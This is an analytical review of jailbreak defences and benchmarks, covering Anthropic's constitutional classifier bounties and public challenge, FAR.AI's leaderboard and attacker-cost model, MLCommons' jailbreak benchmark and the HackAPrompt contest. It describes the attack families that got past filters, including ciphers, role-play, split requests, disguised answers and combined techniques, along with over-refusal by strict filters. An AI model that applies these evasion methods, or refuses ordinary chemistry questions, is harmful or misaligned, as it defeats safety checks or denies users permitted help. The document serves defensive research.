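One rule concerns the form of a request rather than its subject. The input filter blocks any attempt to teach the model a code or cipher, even for an innocent message. Anthropic included this rule because it knew attackers use codes to get answers past the output filter. The company had to understand this class of attack to write the rule, but it didn't need a list of every code.

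Sharma and colleagues had first tried something closer to the catalogue approach. In preliminary experiments, they trained a model on successful red-teaming attacks, but the protection did not reliably carry over from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to computer code. This was one reason they turned to filters.

### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet by inviting 405 of 800 applicants to a bounty programme run with the security company HackerOne. They set ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To win the full amount, a participant had to get all ten questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

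About 183 people actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. In nine of the 113 reports, participants got answers to more than six questions in half the detail of an unprotected model. No report had more than five answers in full detail, and the most successful participant got six across all of their reports. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because a programming mistake let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who developed the next generation of filters, also found that such mistakes can act as jailbreaks. A catalogue of prompts would not help a developer find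 such mistakes.

The most successful participants mostly got around the grading rather than the filters. Some reworded a question until it was almost harmless, while others obtained very long answers that happened to include enough of the points needed to pass. When Sharma and colleagues tried a tenth of the bounty prompts on a model with no safety training, only about 16% succeeded, probably because participants had often changed what the question meant. The rate fell to 14% with ordinary safety training, 2% with the input filter added, and 0.5% with both filters added.

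The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to use. The bounty therefore showed only that a filter this strict could withstand thousands of hours of attack.

Sharma and colleagues argue that even leaky filters could do much to stop a project with many steps. In their model, a person with an unprotected AI model completes each step with a probability of 95%. With the filters, the person has a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's six questions out of ten. Otherwise, they get a partial answer, which gives them only a 50% chance of completing the step. The chance of completing N steps falls from

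0.95^N to (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5)^N = 0.77^N

The chance of completing a 50-step project falls from about 8% to about two in a million, assuming that the steps are independent and that one failure ends the project. A real criminal could ask again or look elsewhere, so the actual benefit could be much smaller. The calculation still shows why Anthropic cares most about universal jailbreaks, since an attacker who has one no longer faces a new obstacle at every step.

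### A filter people could use

For the second version, Sharma and colleagues trained smaller filters on rules about chemical weapons alone and tested them on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them.

The test included techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training examples, some designed to get past filters. The output filters did even better on these than on familiar techniques. Sharma and colleagues give two likely reasons. The output filter checks only the answer, so a new way of disguising the question may not make the answer look unfamiliar. The new techniques also tended to make the model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

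This is good evidence that defenders can stop some attacks they haven't seen. However, the filters were trained on other jailbreak styles, so the result doesn't show how well they would work without any catalogue. The researchers also used their jailbreak dataset to set the filters' sensitivity, which may have improved the results slightly, and the attacks they tested didn't adapt to the filters.

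The filters added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase too small to be statistically significant. They had a larger effect on chemistry. The filters blocked another 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat, roughly doubling the refusals, and wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

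### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the filters. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who together had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model and spent about 3,700 hours. The same number of people passed the first question, so Anthropic apparently didn't count those who never got past it.

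Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. The first was Valen Tagliabue, the jailbreaker with a background in psychology. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova was the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another participant's jailbreak borderline universal, because it needed changes for some questions and part of the answer to the last question. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

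Participants in the bounty had spent more hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype they attacked was much stricter, the questions were different, and the later challenge was open to everyone. The most natural explanation is that a filter that blocks fewer honest users is also easier for attackers to get past. The result also fits the gap Google found between static and adaptive tests.

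The most successful strategies in the challenge involved codes, role-play, innocuous substitutes for sensitive words, and prompt injection, all of which were already well known. Knowing these general kinds of attack did not enable Anthropic to stop every version of them, so it is doubtful that a longer catalogue alone would have helped.

The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal without expert knowledge might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, so participants could keep attacking the same system. A company running a real service could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the filters, and could retrain the filters after an attack, as Peng and colleagues had proposed.

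### The dispute over the challenge data

Pliny the Liberator took part in the challenge but gave up before it ended. He told Latent Space that he had passed about four levels with a modified version of an old jailbreak when the interface stopped giving him new questions. He kept resubmitting his earlier answer and reached the end that way. Anthropic said it had fixed a bug and that nobody had yet won, and he was back at the beginning.

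Pliny then asked what he would gain by starting again, and whether Anthropic would publish the data it was "farming from the community for free". TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a Twitter user who also objected that the community was working without reward to increase profits on closed models. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, but Pliny refused to take part unless the company released the data.

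He argued that AI companies don't have enough researchers to explore everything a model might do, so they depend on outsiders. Those outsiders need good tools and should be able to see the results of their collective work. He would accept a delay before publication and said it was fine to keep a dataset from a direct enemy, but he objected to how little AI safety researchers share even with people on their own side.

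According to Pliny, the challenge ended without any release of the data. In its account of the results, Anthropic names the winners and describes the successful strategies in general terms, but doesn't mention his request. The company says it will use the findings to improve its filters.

The challenge supports Pliny's claim that companies need outsiders, since outsiders found a universal jailbreak within a week. But they found it without access to everyone else's attempts, so the result supports inviting many people to attack a system more than it supports publishing what they find. Publishing the records would also have released successful attacks and detailed answers about chemical weapons. Anthropic could have given vetted researchers access to the records, or published the failed attempts after a delay, which would have met some of Pliny's demands at less risk.

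Pliny also complained that the automated judge made many mistakes. Anthropic reported that its grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question, but that correcting the errors would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that asking for a single jailbreak that worked on all eight levels felt like changing the rules partway through. However, VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, published the day the challenge opened, had already described the task this way.

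Pliny's more basic objection to the filters is that an experienced attacker will switch to another model. This is a serious problem if a comparable model has weaker safeguards, and better filters on Claude would not solve it. Publishing attacks on Claude would not solve it either, unless other developers were willing and able to act on them.

### Reading the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed in the first generation of filters. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others had the model disguise its answer. Some disguised answers made sense only alongside the prompt, and the output filter checked answers without it.

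Such attacks can make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA's hardest questions, but 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about this difference between the attacks because it suggests that someone could find another that degrades the answers less.

To fix this, the researchers built an "exchange" filter that reads the answer together with the prompt. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair of filters, so they tried screening exchanges first with a filter that needed less compute. This first filter could raise many false alarms because it didn't block suspicious exchanges, but only passed them to a second, more compute-intensive filter.

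In the final system, the first check is a probe, like those Kirch and colleagues trained. It reuses numbers the protected model has already computed, so it adds almost no cost. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, and the system combined their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

The combination worked better than either part alone, apparently because the two made different mistakes.

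Cunningham and colleagues ran new bounties with eight questions and rewards of up to $35,000. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost of filters (first generation = 100) | Refusals in real use |
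|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system is much cheaper to run. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

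The evidence for greater robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four vulnerabilities, so finding one could be luck. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. That is better evidence that the redesign helped. The bounties also differed in their questions and rewards, and the filters protected different models.

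Anthropic also describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that figure is the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues had measured. In the newer comparison, the first-generation filters refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was about a third.

### How long a universal jailbreak takes

If no filter is perfect, the time an expert needs to break one is an important measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that four jailbreaks of the first-generation filter obtained answers to all eight questions, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours. Only one jailbreak of the exchange filter did the same, and it took 100 hours. That is a large increase, but the 100-hour figure is one person's estimate.

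Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two filters in sequence, but other experts did. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that these experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a bounty winner may therefore reflect who took part as much as the strength of the defence.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked various versions of the filters, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report how long those specialists took. Specialist times would be a more useful benchmark than bounty hours, which combine the work of skilled attackers with that of many people who made little progress.

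Even 100 hours is only two or three weeks of full-time work. A state or a well-funded criminal group could easily put in that much time, while somebody acting alone might give up or get caught. A published jailbreak would spare that person the work until the developer repaired the filter.

### Starting from the defence

Two other papers argue more broadly for paying less attention to which attacks work. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, from the AI company Scale, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that the many papers on red-teaming, taken together, do not address the right problems. They want researchers to test models against clear product safety specifications rather than abstract ethical principles or social biases. They also want tests to reflect what real attackers might do and to cover the whole system, including measures such as detecting and banning malicious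 users.

A filter that looks for forbidden content works best when people can agree on what to forbid. Anthropic's constitution for chemical weapons specifies this clearly, partly because an international treaty already lists the chemicals that matter most. A constitution for fraud or hacking would be harder to write, because the same text may help a criminal or someone trying to stop the crime.

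The case for looking at the whole system is strong too. Cunningham and colleagues identified serious red-teamers in their records by selecting users whose queries the filters refused more than 5% of the time. In real use, the final system refused about 0.05% of queries. Somebody who spent 30 hours looking for a jailbreak would probably stand out, unless they spread the work over many accounts. The company could ban them without understanding the attack.

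In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) propose sorting attacks by the defence they are meant to defeat. They divide safeguards into four "checkpoints", based on whether a safeguard examines the prompt or the answer, and whether it looks for particular words or the intention behind them. A developer could then see which part of the system needs work. A taxonomy based on how attackers write their prompts may not show this.

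In 3,312 single-message tests of 13 techniques on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack success rate was 22.6%. A weighted score that also counted partial leaks of harmful information was 52.7%. Checks for suspicious words in the prompt did best on the weighted score, where lower is better, at 13%, while checks on answers scored 72% to 79%.

The poor results for checks on answers don't contradict Anthropic's results. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju used prompts from four general collections of harmful requests, whereas Anthropic built its filters for a few kinds of weapon. They also had no access to the companies' systems and assumed that each technique tested a particular checkpoint. A high score might mean that the checkpoint is weak, that it doesn't exist, or that the technique also got past something else. A developer could run the same kind of test on its own filters and find out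 which explanation is right.

Both papers weaken the idea that defenders should try to list every attack, but catalogues still have a use. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju took their techniques from existing taxonomies and earlier research. Wang and colleagues recommend imitating real attackers, which requires some record of what those attackers do. Anthropic's researchers used attacks from earlier red-teaming to set the sensitivity of a filter, and they tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never been used in training.

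Cunningham and colleagues also warn that developers who rely only on artificial tests may fit their defences too closely to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular red-teaming by people. Such red-teaming revealed the weaknesses that led them to redesign the filters.

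## FAR.AI and MLCommons: benchmarks built from known jailbreaks

Anthropic's researchers used old attacks partly to test their filters. Two groups have since built benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) almost entirely from known jailbreaks. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, ranked leading models by how well they resisted combinations of mostly public techniques. Later that year the industry consortium MLCommons published the first full results from its own benchmark. A catalogue used this way shows which models attackers can break and how easily, though it may not make any model safer by itself.

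### Millions of attacks from 67 techniques

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques from research papers, code repositories and the forums and chat servers where people share jailbreaks, and added a few of their own. They rewrote most of what they found because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of popular prompts. Llama 3 refused famous jailbreaks almost every time, which suggests they were right to rewrite them.

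Of the 67 techniques, 23 carry the forbidden request. Another 21 support it, for example by giving the model a persona, and 17 change its form, for example by encoding or translating it. The other 6 are fixed follow-up messages that the attacker sends after the first reply. An attack combines one technique that carries the request with any number of supporting ones, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up.

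Choosing three techniques from 67 gives 47,905 possible sets (67 × 66 × 65 / 6), though some would not make a workable attack, and attackers can use more than three. The 21 supporting techniques alone allow 2²¹ selections, or about 2.1 million, because each can be present or absent. Timm and colleagues put the number of valid attacks at over 100 million. Defenders could study the 67 techniques one by one but can't test every combination, so a defence has to work on combinations its makers have never seen.

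FAR.AI tested a sample of 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer built the other 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice. Both sets drew about equally on the 23 techniques that carry the request.

The researchers tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they tested in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least three quarters of all 72. An attack that passed the last round in any domain counted as a universal jailbreak. This standard is less strict than the one in Anthropic's public challenge, where a universal jailbreak had to work on every question, but the 72 requests cover a wider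 range than Anthropic's eight questions.

An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three automated judges. One checked whether the answer complied, another whether it was relevant, and the third whether it contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

### Two models that held and two that did not

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks |
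|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 |

The jailbreaks were clearly what got the models to answer. When Timm and colleagues asked each of the 360 questions ten times without a jailbreak, Grok answered only 15 of them at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude answered none.

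On Grok, 77% of the attacks guided by the expert red-teamer were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Both sets drew on the same 67 techniques, so the advantage came from knowing which ones to combine. The red-teamer relied on a few effective techniques and left out many that did nothing or made an attack worse. The expert-guided attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, which suggests that the red-teamer exploited existing weak points more efficiently but didn't find new kinds.

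This is only one person's selection, but it is relevant to what a jailbreaking course would teach. Anyone can find most of the 67 techniques online, but learning which ones work well together would make a student a better tester and save a criminal a lot of time.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. Google's service blocked at least 97% of the plain biological requests before the model could answer, and SpaceXAI's blocked over 80%, but neither blocked any plain cyberattack requests this way. This is consistent with filters for a forbidden subject also stopping attacks their designers haven't seen. But early blocking can't be the only defense that works, because GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak about chemical weapons even though OpenAI's service blocked under 3% of the plain requests in advance.

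The judges' errors also make the biology result less certain than the others. People checked 600 answers and found that the judges had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only about 67% and fail the test. Even so, ten expert-guided attacks on the older Grok 4.3 passed in biology. None passed there on Grok 4.5, but it did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

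Judging errors probably don't explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. People who reviewed a sample of 200 attempts on two of those companies' earlier models found no successful jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences, including Anthropic's classifiers, and say that developers have described these defences publicly. If so, Google and SpaceXAI had access to both a list of attacks and a description of the remedies, but had not acted on them. It is not clear that a longer catalogue would have changed that, although a public ranking might. The ranking describes only July 2026. By December, when iAfrica reported on Gray Swan's tracker, all four companies had released newer models.

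### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI also measures robustness by the average dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It spent roughly $3,700 on random search against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Divided by the number of jailbreaks found, that is about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also model a thrifty attacker who works through the attacks in random order. The attacker tries each one on 8 requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. Those that survive get a full test on 103 requests, the number needed to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time. The expected cost is

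c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (n / W) × R

where c is the average price of a request, s the share of attacks that pass the first check, n the number of attacks in the pool, and W the number expected to pass both checks. R raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to stumble on than ten different ideas.

Testing 16 attacks in full would take 1,648 requests. If one of the 16 is universal, as on Grok, and only that one passes the quick check, the attacker needs 8 requests for each of the 15 failures and 103 for the success, or 223 in total. By this method, the cost in each domain except biology is between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini.

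When no attack succeeds, W is zero and the formula gives no answer. The researchers then use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a share p of all possible attacks is universal, the chance that 1,000 random attacks all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% when p is above about 3/1,000. After 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in 333 is universal, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 attacks to find one. FAR.AI estimates that this would cost more than $14,200.

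That comes to about $43 per attack, or 41 cents per request if the attacker tests every attack on all 103 requests. The published bound seems to be based on this full testing, because it hardly changes whether or not the attacker uses the quick check. But the averages for Grok and Gemini come from a search that dropped most failures early. If the $5,000 search on Gemini had found nothing, the rule of three would have given a bound of only about a third of that, or $1,700.

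FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the spread between the models as "over a hundredfold". It would be fairer to compare attackers who test everything in full, for whom Timm and colleagues estimate costs per domain of $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. The minimum for the other two models, $14,200, is 15 to 20 times the cost for Grok but only about 2 to 7 times the cost for Gemini. Because that figure is a minimum, the real gap could be far larger. The order of the models stayed the same under every assumption the researchers tried, and the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for "a hundredfold".

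The bound is also the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates the Grok result too, by claiming that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, when the figure is for a jailbreak that works in at least one.

All the estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Anyone without it would also need time and skill. Davies measures how much expert work a jailbreak takes, and reports that for some models this rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. He also finds that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it resists jailbreaks, which fits FAR.AI's finding that leading models differ widely.

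### A floor, not a ceiling

FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds tested reliably gets it to give usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. FAR.AI presents this as a minimum, so a model that passes may still be easy to break in some other way. Failing means that a model lacks protection competitors already have.

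The most important thing Timm and colleagues left out is adaptive attacks, because running them on so many requests would cost too much. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6, the model family that includes Sol, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety report.

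The results for the previous model, GPT-5.5, were similar. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. FAR.AI found none when it ran 1,500 attacks on the same model. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw in the meantime, but passing a catalogue of static attacks is weak evidence about what a skilled person could do.

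Results also depend on the models' settings. FAR.AI ran the models at high levels of reasoning, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak, though it first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that turning on reasoning in an older model, Grok 4.1 Fast, reduced the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by 45 percentage points. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), reasoning is off by default in that model, so a ranking based on the safer setting could mislead people who never change it.

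FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate. Its count treats all universal jailbreaks as equal, whereas a draft system described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* would rate their severity. FAR.AI also did not measure over-refusal. Anthropic's service correctly blocked all 360 plain harmful requests before Claude could answer, but a service that blocked every question about chemistry would have scored just as well.

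### The MLCommons taxonomy and the resilience gap

FAR.AI asked how easily an attacker can find one jailbreak that works repeatedly. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) asked how much less safe a model becomes when harmful requests are presented as jailbreaks.

They chose their attacks with a taxonomy that sorts attacks by how they get past a model's safeguards. It has four families, divided into eight categories and then into 17 mechanisms. Each attack goes only under its dominant mechanism. This rule is meant to ensure that two people classify an attack the same way, and it lets readers see which areas a test leaves out. The drawback is that an attack combining several techniques, like those FAR.AI used, has to go under a single heading.

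The first full version contains 12 attacks, with at least one from each category. Maple and colleagues left one out of the results because their automated judge couldn't assess it properly. It was the only attack in its category, so the results cover 11 attacks in seven of the eight categories, and at least six of the 17 mechanisms went untested.

The researchers used these attacks to rewrite 264 plain requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Besides weapons, the harms include violent crime, hate, defamation and invasion of privacy. FAR.AI did not test these last four, but companies running ordinary chatbots also have to deal with them.

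Maple and colleagues tested eight models with published weights. Three were fairly small: Google's Gemma 3N E4B, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The five larger ones were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Google's Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. They left out closed models because they could not control what the companies did with the test prompts, and because some companies' terms may forbid such tests. As a result, the two benchmarks have no model in common, so their rankings cannot be checked against each other.

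Each model received every request both plainly and as a jailbreak. The resilience gap is the difference in the share of safe answers:

resilience gap = safe answers to plain requests − safe answers to jailbreaks

Across all the models, the attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points.

Maple and colleagues chose requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely in an earlier trial, but that most had answered safely. They wanted really harmful requests that models usually refuse, because a request the model already answers can't show whether a jailbreak works. Because the requests were selected this way, the 11.08% doesn't estimate how often people get unsafe answers in ordinary use.

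The results for different kinds of harm show why the starting point matters:

| Kind of harm | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

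The gap was widest for violent crime, where the models had done best on plain requests. They gave unsafe answers to three of the 192 plain requests in that category, but to one in six of the jailbreaks. The models had learned to refuse a plainly worded request without learning to refuse it in disguise, which agrees with what Jiang and colleagues found when they trained a model on plain requests alone. The smaller gaps for privacy and sexual content do not mean that the models were safer there, because a model that answered every harmful request would have a gap of zero.

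Among the taxonomy's attack types, those based on role-play or templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and those that placed the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, small changes to the text and direct orders to ignore the rules each had rates between 12% and 15%. Maple and colleagues point out that some models may have failed to read the encoded requests, as GPT-3.5 Turbo once did. Encodings could therefore become more dangerous as models improve.

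### Models that seem safer under attack

The gap differed sharply between small and large models. The three small models averaged about 21 points, so for the overall average to be 7.57, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the same requests asked plainly.

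Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations but cannot yet choose between them. The models may have failed to interpret some disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to interpret some disguised answers. The models may also have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks, as Llama 3 seems to have done with famous ones.

Refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak stops the attack. Maple and colleagues think this may do little harm to honest users, because few people need to write that way. Jiang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. When all the training examples in that style were harmful, their model refused many harmless requests written the same way.

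Testing a model on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak would help show whether it refuses because of the style or the harm. If it refused those too, it would be reacting to the style. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of over 1,010 expert-written attacks, pairs each attack with a harmless prompt and reports over-refusal alongside the risk score. Neither FAR.AI nor MLCommons does this yet, though Maple and colleagues say they may test these two causes of refusal separately in future.

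### How far to trust the judge

MLCommons used a group of language models to decide which answers were unsafe. Measured against human labels, the models marked 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. Maple and colleagues chose this balance because they considered missing an unsafe answer the worse mistake. FAR.AI's judges raised few false alarms but missed many successful jailbreaks, so FAR.AI's counts are more likely to be too low, while false alarms may make MLCommons's figures too high.

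But the error rates don't fit the benchmark's own results. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of all safe answers, at least 37.9% of the benchmark's answers would have counted as unsafe, even if every one had been safe. Under attack, only 18.65% did. The 859 answers that people labelled must therefore have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark, perhaps because they included fewer outright refusals. Nobody can use the published error rates to correct the 18.65% figure or estimate its error.

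The human labels are also limited, because only one person labelled each answer after the first 40. Nine people labelled those 40 and agreed well on which were unsafe. Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the rates as precise, but argue that comparisons between models are more reliable because the same judge assessed them all. That helps only if the judge makes the same mistakes with every model. Part of the resilience gap will also reflect the judge unless it makes the same mistakes with plain and jailbroken requests. For example, it might be more likely to mark an answer unsafe if the format is strange, which would make the gap look too wide.

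An earlier version of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues caution that the fall to 7.57 doesn't show that models have improved, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions.

### Whether to publish the test

MLCommons has published its taxonomy but not the attacks it used, the finished prompts or the code that produced them. It withholds these partly to avoid helping attackers, especially against models whose developers can't recall downloaded copies. It also wants to prevent overfitting, in which a developer trains a model on the test and raises its score without making it safer in general. For example, Jiang and colleagues trained a model on famous jailbreak templates. A benchmark made of those templates would have shown a large improvement, even though the model resisted other attacks hardly any better than before.

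Maple and colleagues also keep secret which language models make up the judge, so that developers can't tune a model to score well with it. They treat every publication as irreversible and consider the worst harm it could realistically cause. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the rest under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attacks.

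The benchmark is only partly secret, because its 264 plain requests come from a public practice set. Training a model on that set would probably improve its answers to the plain requests more than its answers to the jailbreaks, which would widen the resilience gap and make the model look less robust. MLCommons intends to use private requests in later versions.

JailbreakBench, released in 2024, was more open than the MLCommons test. Maple and colleagues say it had a fixed list of harmful behaviours and required people who submitted an attack to publish its prompts. Anyone could then rerun the attack, dispute a verdict or try a new defence against the same prompts. Outsiders need permission to do any of this with the MLCommons test. That is a serious loss because the test's judge makes so many mistakes, and an independent reader might have found out where they came from.

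Benchmarks can also be partly open. Scale AI has published 500 of its prompts and keeps others private to guard against contamination. If a model did much better on the public prompts than on comparable private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones. FAR.AI gave the companies its full report before publication and offers it on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers. The public version leaves out which techniques worked best.

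FAR.AI can also limit the benefit of memorising old prompts by drawing new combinations from a pool of over 100 million whenever it tests a model. But Timm and colleagues also suggest that developers generate such combinations in bulk to improve their safeguards. A developer that did this would be training on the same 67 techniques that the next test uses, so a good score would be little evidence that its safeguards work against other techniques. To find out whether they do, FAR.AI would have to hold back some techniques so that developers could not train on them.

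## HackAPrompt: teaching jailbreaks through an open competition

FAR.AI's red-teamer found universal jailbreaks far more often than a random search using the same 67 techniques, so skill at attacking models matters. Learn Prompting, an organisation that teaches people to write prompts for language models, has tried to spread that skill through open competitions called HackAPrompt. Learn Prompting's founder, Sander Schulhoff, ran the first in 2023, and another followed in 2025 with OpenAI among the sponsors.

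### Ten challenges and a harmless phrase

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries entered the 2023 contest. Each of the ten challenges imitated an ordinary application, such as a translator or a tool that suggests film titles. The application's instructions surrounded whatever the contestant typed. Contestants had to override those instructions and make the model print a fixed, harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key. The target models were OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT and Google's Flan-T5.

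The organisers chose this goal because a computer could check it and nobody had to produce anything dangerous. They suggest that someone who can force a model to print an arbitrary phrase may also be able to make it write something toxic. That is plausible, but developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, not harmless ones. The contest mainly tested how well a model keeps to an application's instructions, so it is weaker evidence about jailbreaks that have to overcome a refusal.

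Contestants worked alone or in teams of up to four and could make 500 submissions a day. Thirteen sponsors, including OpenAI, Scale AI and Hugging Face, gave money, computing credits or books, and the prizes came to $37,500. The organisers wanted short attacks, because some defenders had proposed limiting how much a user can type. They scored each successful prompt as

score = m × d × (L − number of tokens)

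where d is the difficulty of the challenge, from 1 to 10, and m is 2 for an attack on ChatGPT, which had been harder to fool in trials, and 1 for the other models. The paper gives L as 100,000 in its formula but 10,000 in its worked example. With either value, an attack on ChatGPT that used 4,000 tokens earned more than the shortest possible attack on another model. One team found a technique for ChatGPT that needed prompts about that long, and its score jumped. For a while, a rule meant to encourage short attacks led contestants to write very long ones.

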